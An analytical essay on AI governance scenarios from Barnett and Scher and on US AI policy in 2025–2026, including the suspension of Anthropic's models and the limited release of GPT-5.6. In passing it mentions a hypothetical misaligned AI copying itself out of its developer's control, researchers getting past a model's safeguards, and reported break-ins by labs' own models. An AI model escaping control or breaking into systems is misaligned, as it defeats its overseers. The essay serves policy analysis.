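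Weak security at private companies helps to meet the conditions for the Threat of Sabotage scenario. A foreign intelligence service that can read a company's files can follow its progress, and one that can also alter them may be able to ruin a training run. Barnett and Scher say the scenario needs security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing models but weak enough to let states spy and interfere. Security that could keep out any state would remove one of the worst dangers of Light-Touch, the theft of models, but it would also make the threat of sabotage a weaker check on the companies. It might make a crisis more violent, since a rival that could no longer quietly corrupt a training run might consider bombing the data centre.

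How much this matters depends on which danger one fears more. Someone who trusts American companies more than their foreign rivals will want the best security available. Barnett and Scher do not think anyone can win a race to superintelligence, so they have reason to value another country's ability to stop a reckless American company.

Light-Touch is not ideal for deterrence, though. A rival would have to watch several companies instead of one national project, and it could not recall an open-weight model after its release. If a little more training could make an existing model dangerous, the rival might get almost no warning. Repeated sabotage may also stop working as companies learn to defend themselves. The precedents Barnett and Scher mention, such as the cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes, involved state projects, and they leave open whether countries have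 sabotaged private companies in the same way.

Barnett and Scher rate Threat of Sabotage better than Light-Touch on loss of control because it would keep AI weaker for longer. But it would not solve the problem, because two countries that had stopped seeking an advantage over each other could still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons.

### Two hoped-for endings

Barnett and Scher know of no satisfactory plan for continuing on the present course without a major risk of extinction, but they describe some hopeful ways that course might end. These are defensive technology, a decisive advantage for American companies, and a treaty with China. Either of these last two would turn Light-Touch into something close to another scenario.

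In the company-led ending, the United States uses a strong military lead to make other countries accept agreements about AI. Barnett and Scher compare this to the story in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. This ending is much like the National Project, except that private companies are largely in charge. Light-Touch would lose most of its advantage over the National Project here, because an attempt to dominate other countries brings back the high risks of war and lock-in. Misuse would still be a danger before this ending is reached.

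The plan might also fail to achieve its own goals. In discussing the National Project, Barnett and Scher point out that superintelligence may not be able to prevent nuclear retaliation and that rivals may attack before the advantage is complete. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark argues that the strategy, which Amodei and RAND call the "entente", is against American security interests regardless of one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

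The treaty ending is less aggressive. Barnett and Scher imagine that the United States and China let each other monitor their AI projects closely enough to be confident that neither is secretly building superintelligence or seeking a decisive advantage. The two countries then slowly make their systems more capable and eventually reach superintelligence under each other's supervision.

Barnett and Scher cite O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) as an example. *Chips for Peace* proposes that member states regulate their own AI developers, share the benefits of AI with poorer countries, and keep dangerous systems away from states that do not join. International inspectors and other members would check compliance, and a state that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and models. O'Keefe's proposal centres on the United States and its democratic allies and leaves China's membership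 open, so the US-China bargain is Barnett and Scher's adaptation.

This proposal suits Light-Touch in one respect. O'Keefe thinks it would probably work best if private companies do most of the development, because states may find it harder to regulate their own military projects. But governments might still be lenient with companies they regard as national champions, and nobody yet knows whether inspectors could verify the use of chips at an acceptable cost. O'Keefe also warned that the scheme would be much weaker if China built an independent chip industry and did not join. The American chip rule of November 2026 may give China another reason to build such an industry.

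Barnett and Scher think both endings require alignment to be fairly easy, because both involve building superintelligence. In the company-led ending, a company that could not direct its superintelligence would have no advantage to use, and MIRI expects the AI systems themselves would end up with the power.

The treaty's inspectors can count chips, watch training runs and test what a model can do, but they have no reliable way to tell whether a very capable model has the right goals. Two countries could keep every promise about openness and still build a misaligned system together. Barnett and Scher therefore think it is currently impossible to enforce a treaty that bans misaligned AI while allowing broad progress. O'Keefe acknowledges part of this problem, noting that current alignment methods rely on people judging an AI system's behaviour, which becomes harder as the behaviour becomes more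 complicated.

Amodei is more hopeful about alignment. He accepts that misalignment is a real risk and not trivial to address, but says no one can show from first principles that it is even likely. In his view, models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from human writing, which makes them less likely to pursue a single goal ruthlessly. He thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively and carefully.

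Some developers also hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if companies had a detailed plan and were far more cautious than they are now. They worry that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, while more capable ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. This is a good reason not to depend on automated research, though it might still succeed.

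If alignment proved hard, the treaty would leave the world in a better position than the race for a decisive advantage, because the United States and China would already have the inspectors and records of chip locations that they would need for a Halt. Barnett and Scher complain that proposals like O'Keefe's put too little emphasis on being able to stop.

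## Whether governments stay out of AI development

Light-Touch may not last long enough to reach any of these endings. Barnett and Scher think the scenario is likely in the short term but not "tenable forever", because private companies will build systems that significantly affect national security, for instance by helping people create new weapons of mass destruction. They also find it hard to imagine governments not becoming more involved, given how important they expect AI to be to the economy and military power.

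"AI Governance to Avoid Extinction" uses "untenable" both to predict that governments will not stay out of AI development and to warn that the world might well not survive if they did. The warning rests on the dangers of misuse, misalignment and a disrupted balance of power. Either claim could be right without the other. Governments might step in to deal with a danger that was never very great, or they might stay out until a catastrophe proved the warning right. The events of 2025 and 2026 are evidence only about whether governments will stay out.

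The prediction that governments will become more involved is fairly easy to satisfy. Barnett and Scher give no date or threshold, and a government can become more involved without leaving Light-Touch, since the scenario already allows for security requirements and some regulation of racing. The record so far supports this prediction much better than a stricter one, that company executives will stop being in charge of AI development.

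### Two exits and what might trigger them

Barnett and Scher describe two main ways out of Light-Touch. The United States could move towards a National Project or an Off Switch.

The government might start a National Project if AI acquires an ability it wants to control alone. Barnett and Scher don't settle which abilities would qualify, but their example is the "Critical" level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in OpenAI's safety framework. If that is the right trigger, researchers could estimate when the government will step in by forecasting when models will reach that level. The decision might also depend on how much of a lead the country would gain by pooling its computing power, and on whether the companies' leaders and employees want the government more involved. Barnett and Scher expect the move toward a National Project to begin modestly, with help for company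 security, funding for computing infrastructure and export controls, some of which was already happening when they wrote.

The Off Switch needs more political will, and "AI Governance to Avoid Extinction" puts some hope in warning shots, which are AI emergencies that make the world much more aware of the danger. One example is a misaligned system that copies itself out of its developer's control and tries to gain power. The paper adds that such an event helps only if humanity survives it. Support might also come from people who don't worry about misalignment, since an Off Switch would be useful against terrorism too, and AI companies could argue for one themselves.

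By August 2026 the team had become quite pessimistic about warning shots. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, published on 4 August, lists what a successful one would require. The event must be likely, and it must come while there is still time to respond. It must be shocking, sudden, and unexpected enough that people reconsider their beliefs. People must also blame AI for it and turn against further AI development rather than ask for more. Finally, somebody must have a workable policy ready, though the team left this out of its grading because it depends little on the event itself.

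An engineered pandemic would easily be shocking enough, but it would be hard to blame on AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and showing that AI had helped design a virus would be even harder. The company whose model was used might not have kept the conversation, or might prefer to hide it. A pandemic would also give people a reason to want more AI, to develop treatments and watch for the next outbreak. Military uses of AI could similarly increase demand for it, since most generals would want AI-written software that let one drone defeat ten.

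Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure look somewhat more promising as warning shots. The team's best precedent is the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which involved no AI but caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the south-eastern United States. However, people get used to attacks that worsen gradually, and the obvious response is to use AI for defence. The team concludes that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response, so nobody should wait for one.

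*Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, also argues that a superintelligence that had escaped human control would not make a clumsy mistake that gives people a second chance, so a warning would almost have to come from a much weaker system. People might learn the wrong lesson from it, for example that AI companies must hurry to build better defences.

The team's pessimism about warning shots applies much more to the Off Switch than to government involvement in general. The team counts a warning shot as successful only if it leads to action that would prevent extinction. A cyberattack that led Congress to require tests and licences might not meet that standard, but it could still end the Light-Touch scenario.

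### The American record in 2025 and 2026

The European Union already has binding rules in its AI Act, but Barnett and Scher define the scenario by US policy. Federal policy in 2025 was to regulate less. On 20 January President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The federal government also tried to restrain some of the states. A later order called for a national policy framework for AI, and the Justice Department then joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. States such as New York and California meanwhile passed laws on the most advanced models.

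In the spring of 2026 officials became worried that foreign militaries or intelligence services, including those of Russia and China, could exploit the software flaws that some AI models are good at finding, according to DW. Anthropic had limited its Mythos Preview model to vetted members of Project Glasswing, a programme for cyber defenders. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign an order on the subject on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. BGR describes the order Trump signed on 2 June as a scaled-back version.

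In *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump told agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and assigned the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". He also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) described this as 30 days before public release, but under the order's wording the public might have to wait longer. JURIST also reported an objection from Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, that companies could still release powerful models.

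Ten days later, on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released these two versions of one model on 9 June, Fable 5 for general use and the less restricted Mythos 5 for trusted partners. As it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both from everyone.

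The government has not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It issued the order in response to a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously to the concern, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic replied that much weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. These are the company's own tests, but outside experts also doubted the danger. About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed a letter asking the government to drop the controls, Fortune (2026) reported.

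On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list at any time. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.

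While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first request of its kind before a launch. OpenAI agreed. Quartz (2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access customer by customer, and about 20 partners had access at first. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, but said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

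The framework was due by 1 August. In mid-October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration still had not published it, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. The administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

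### Whether this is still Light-Touch

Company executives still direct AI development, as they do in the Light-Touch scenario. Anthropic and OpenAI choose what models to train, how large to make them and when to start. The June order does not limit these choices, and the controls on Anthropic concerned access to two finished models.

In Barnett and Scher's description, the government also mostly leaves the companies' daily operations alone, and it is less clear that this still holds. For about two weeks Anthropic could not let its foreign employees use its best models, and officials then decided which customers could buy OpenAI's. These heavy interventions lasted 27 days in total, from the order to Anthropic until the public release of GPT-5.6, and both companies then went back to selling their models widely. The summer of 2026 therefore looks like a brief departure from Light-Touch, followed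 by a return to a somewhat more supervised version of it.

The summer's measures could also be the start of a National Project, but they show no sign that the government wants to direct the building of superintelligence, which that scenario requires. Barnett and Scher say a National Project starts when the government helps domestic companies with security and imposes export controls on AI, and both happened. On 5 June Trump told the national security agencies to help protect data centres and advanced AI, and to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. But the government has not merged the companies or taken over their computing power, and Barnett and Scher expect it to buy models and protect data centres in Light-Touch as well.

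Export controls are especially poor evidence of where policy is heading, because they could be a step toward either way out of the Light-Touch scenario. The same is true of the licensing rule for AI chips that took effect in November.

The order to Anthropic is relevant to the Off Switch, since Barnett and Scher asked whether a president could halt AI development tomorrow, and with what legal powers. One letter, sent on a Friday afternoon, was enough to take an American company's best models away from all its customers. That is useful to know for anyone who wants an Off Switch, but the effect was partly accidental, because the order covered only foreigners. A company that could check its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans. The letter also did not stop Anthropic from training a successor.

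The government acted within days on a report from researchers, without a warning shot or any known victims. This fits Barnett and Scher's view that national security will draw governments in, although officials were worried about AI's ability to hack rather than its ability to make new weapons of mass destruction. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's own models, which became public in late July, were closer to a warning about loss of control, but the government did not halt anything in response.

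The order's test covers only cyber abilities, and the Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, towards protecting systems from attack. A review before release is also too late to address some of the risks that worry MIRI, because a developer can already be using a dangerous model internally. The government has become more involved, as Barnett and Scher predicted, but it has not taken either of their exits from the Light-Touch scenario.

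### Licensing system or political choice

Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, with good reason. The controls on Anthropic were literally a licence requirement, since Lutnick's letter exempted the approved organisations from needing an export licence. OpenAI's release was formally voluntary, but the company received its request about two weeks after seeing what had happened to a competitor. A developer that knows the government can remove a model three days after launch has a strong reason to ask permission first, even if the law doesn't require it.

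The White House denies that companies need its permission to release models. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest entirely with the companies. The official relied on the June order, which Axios summarised as barring any mandatory licensing. However, the order provides only that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. It leaves the government's other powers in place, including the export controls the government used ten days after the order.

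*Fable 6 The Return of the King*, a commentary on LessWrong, takes an intermediate view, arguing that Anthropic has committed to seeking approval only for releases that pose plausible risks, not for every future release. This is still a form of licensing, but a much lighter one, and most products would not need approval. Without the published framework, it is hard to know which releases would. That uncertainty is itself a burden, because a small company cannot easily find out whether it needs to talk to the National Security Agency.

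Free-market think tanks such as the R Street Institute and the Cato Institute have long favoured light rules for AI. People who share their outlook can argue that the intervention was a political choice rather than something the technology made necessary, and the events give them some support. Trump turned down one draft on the day he was to sign it, apparently because one adviser objected. The government then acted against only one company, Anthropic, with which it already had bad relations. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). If Anthropic is right that older models had the same abilities, concern about those abilities alone would not explain why officials singled out its newest models.

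Intervening also had drawbacks. The cybersecurity experts wrote that taking the best tools away from defenders was dangerous while adversaries were advancing. Anthropic warned in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. Barnett and Scher would presumably welcome a halt, but not one that covers only American releases and lets training continue.

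All this shows that the administration could choose how to intervene, but it is weaker evidence that governments can stay out indefinitely. The request to OpenAI suggests that the concern went beyond a quarrel with Anthropic. The administration had also come into office promising to remove restrictions on AI, and its June order still condemned "overly burdensome regulation". If even these officials began reviewing models before release, a government with fewer objections to regulation would probably have done so too. A supporter of light rules could answer that the controls ended in under three weeks, which would be surprising if the pressure to intervene were irresistible.

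The companies' own position also makes a simple return to light rules less likely. Anthropic objected to how the government acted, but wrote that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a transparent and fair process set out in law. It later called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Barnett and Scher had asked whether company leaders would want more government involvement, and at least one leading company does. Such a company might prefer a clear statute to unpublished rules, but it might also favor a statute because smaller competitors would find it harder to comply.

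Congress could settle some of this. The Congressional Research Service describes the choice as either keeping the voluntary approach or requiring tests before release. A bipartisan draft bill from around the time of the June order would set up a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. Democrats won both houses in November and will control them from January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature.
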